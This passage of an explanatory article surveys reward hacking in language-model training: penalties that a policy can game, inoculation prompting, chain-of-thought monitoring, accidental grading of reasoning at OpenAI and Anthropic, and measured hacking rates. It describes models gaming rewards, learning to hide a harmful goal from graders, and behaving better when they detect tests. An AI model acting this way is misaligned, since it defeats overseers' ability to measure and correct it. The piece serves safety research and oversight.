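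The six evaluations are an indirect check on whether the policy gamed the penalty, because the penalty did not depend on them. If learning to hack makes a model misaligned, a policy that learned to hack undetected should have become misaligned too. The baseline's good results are therefore some evidence against large-scale gaming.

But another result in the same paper weakens this inference. When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it hacked more than 99% of the time, yet its misalignment was 75–90% lower than the baseline's. A model can evidently hack almost constantly and still do fairly well on the evaluations. The baseline model had no such permission, so the cases differ, but hacking and misalignment are too loosely related to measure one by the other.

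The experiment also favoured the penalty because the researchers had supplied the knowledge of the hacks and so knew what to look for. The direct test for gaming is to search the rewarded solutions with a detector that was not used in training. In *HACKTRACE*, this test revealed gaming of the word-statistics penalty.

### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

Inoculation prompting gives the model permission to hack during training. In the production experiment, this required changing one line of the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model associates cheating with other bad behaviour, so learning to cheat makes it more likely to behave badly in other ways. If the instructions allow the hack, it no longer counts as cheating, so learning it should be less likely to lead to other bad behaviour.

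They also tried ordinary safety training, in which the model learned from human preferences about its answers to chat-like prompts. It then behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, where it acts through tools over many steps. More varied safety training was effective. A test made up mostly of conversations would have missed the misalignment on agentic tasks, just as checking only a policy's average behavior can miss that it breaks a limit under particular conditions.

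A penalty is meant to stop the hacking, while an inoculation prompt permits it and is meant to limit its effect on the model's other behaviour. Inoculation needs no monitor, so the policy has no penalty to game, but a model that hacks 99% of the time has not learned to do the task honestly. A developer could combine the two, using the prompt to limit the damage from hacks that the monitor misses, but training would then penalise the model for something its instructions permit.

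Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the method can also reduce the unwanted behaviour itself. In one example from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed example answers, they changed the training prompts to request code that works only on the provided test cases. Across four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the desired abilities. The results may differ from those of the production experiment because of the type of training. A prompt can account for a hack in a fixed example, but reinforcement learning keeps rewarding every new hack the model finds.

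Wichers and colleagues also give a way to choose the prompt without training a model on each candidate. The more strongly a prompt brings out the bad behaviour before training, the better it works as an inoculation.

Inoculated models can still misbehave under some prompts, however. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes models trained on examples of insecure code with a prompt that called the models malicious and evil. With no special prompt after training, they rarely showed the wider misalignment that such examples can cause. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out, and prompts about writing code did so to some degree, even one that said the model writes secure code.

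### What a penalty may read

A penalty for hacking has to rely on something the monitor can read. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a plan to cheat is often easiest to spot there. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model that states its intention to cheat in its chain of thought more "monitorable" than one that leaves it out.

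OpenAI researchers found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that penalising a model for what a monitor reads in its written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. The company now advises against such penalties. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the evidence developers should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend tuning graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. They also recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders and cleaning up the training tasks so that fewer hacks earn a reward.

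Other monitors may still read the model's reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a system in which classifiers flag suspicious activity and automated investigators then examine the model's tool use, reasoning and actions. An alarm from that system does not itself change any rewards, so the developer still has a measurement outside training, which it needs to detect a gamed penalty.

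Leaving the model's reasoning out of grading also makes the penalty less sensitive. A program may return the right answers on the visible tests when only the reasoning shows that the model copied those answers. A grader that reads only the program may reward it, while a monitor that reads the reasoning can report the problem to a person. The developer can then repair the task or the grader, but subtracting the monitor's score from the reward would put training pressure on the reasoning.

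### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

OpenAI did not always keep to this separation. It disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of its Instant and mini models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which affected 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three Claude models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

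OpenAI looked for damage in two main ways. It checked whether giving graders the reasoning changed their scores and found no easily measurable effect. It also tracked a score for how well monitors could understand the models, which stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

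Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reviewed the evidence and mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Redwood estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models, but notes that the comparison of graders is too coarse to catch a small effect. Two graders that never see the reasoning might plausibly disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, so a change in 1% of scores caused by seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed.

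The review gives a hypothetical case. In 0.1% of the affected attempts, the model writes that it wants power for harmful ends, and the grader lowers its reward only in those. The model then learns to stop mentioning the goal without losing it. Since the grader scored 1.5% of attempts, this would involve

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015,$$

or 15 attempts in a million. (The review prints a figure ten times as high.) Nothing else in the reasoning would change, so the monitorability score could stay the same. The model would have gamed a penalty that nobody meant to impose.

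Even fifteen in a million can amount to a lot of text, because these training runs are enormous. By the review's guess, the run for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens, of which about 150 million would belong to such attempts. OpenAI also deliberately graded the reasoning in experiments, all but one of which affected more samples than the accident did in any released model. It found no substantial change in the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood Research considers this compelling evidence for those properties but notes that rare admissions of bad goals might respond differently. It estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the accident suppressed such admissions or other worrying statements.

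Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to protect it. Redwood Research notes that rewarding or penalising only a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and thinks this effect may well matter more than the accident did. A model can inherit uninformative reasoning if it is trained on an earlier model's outputs. OpenAI still aims to avoid grading the reasoning, and expects that enough pressure would make the reasoning less informative. By November 2026, OpenAI had reported that it evaluates monitorability during training and before release.

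### How much hacking remains in released models

In August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI said it was adding controls during reinforcement learning against reward hacking, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an earlier effort to discourage hacking by training GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task is impossibly large or poorly specified.

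This gives the model an alternative to cheating or failing, which could make a lighter penalty sufficient. In *HACKTRACE*, where passing earned 1 and failing 0, even a perfect detector would have needed a penalty above 1. If an honest admission earned 0.5, a penalty just above 0.5 would be enough to make admitting defeat the better choice. But the model would then also do better to admit defeat on any problem it expected to solve less than half the time, so too generous a reward would encourage it to give up. (OpenAI does not describe its training in these terms.)

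System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, give some rates of reward hacking. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists reward hacking among the behaviours it investigated. *Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes on the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, compares the two models on impossible tasks, with and without a prompt that discourages hacking.

| Impossible task | Prompt against hacking | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
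|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | no | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a graphical interface | no | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a graphical interface | yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row. The prompt usually reduced hacking, but Opus 4.6 hacked more with it on the graphical tasks. An impossible task leaves no honest way to succeed, so these rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work. Anthropic kept these tests separate from the training environments, so they are a better check than the training reward.

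In independent tests late in 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios and found large differences between developers. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

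These rates show that frequent hacking is avoidable in current models, at least in those scenarios. They don't show how much of the difference comes from penalties, because the models also differ in training data, tasks and other safety training. A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI gave this warning about its earlier results, in which training the o3 model to reason about rules against deception cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. In its 2026 guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models detect tests and to set thresholds that would block further progress, The Indian Express reports.
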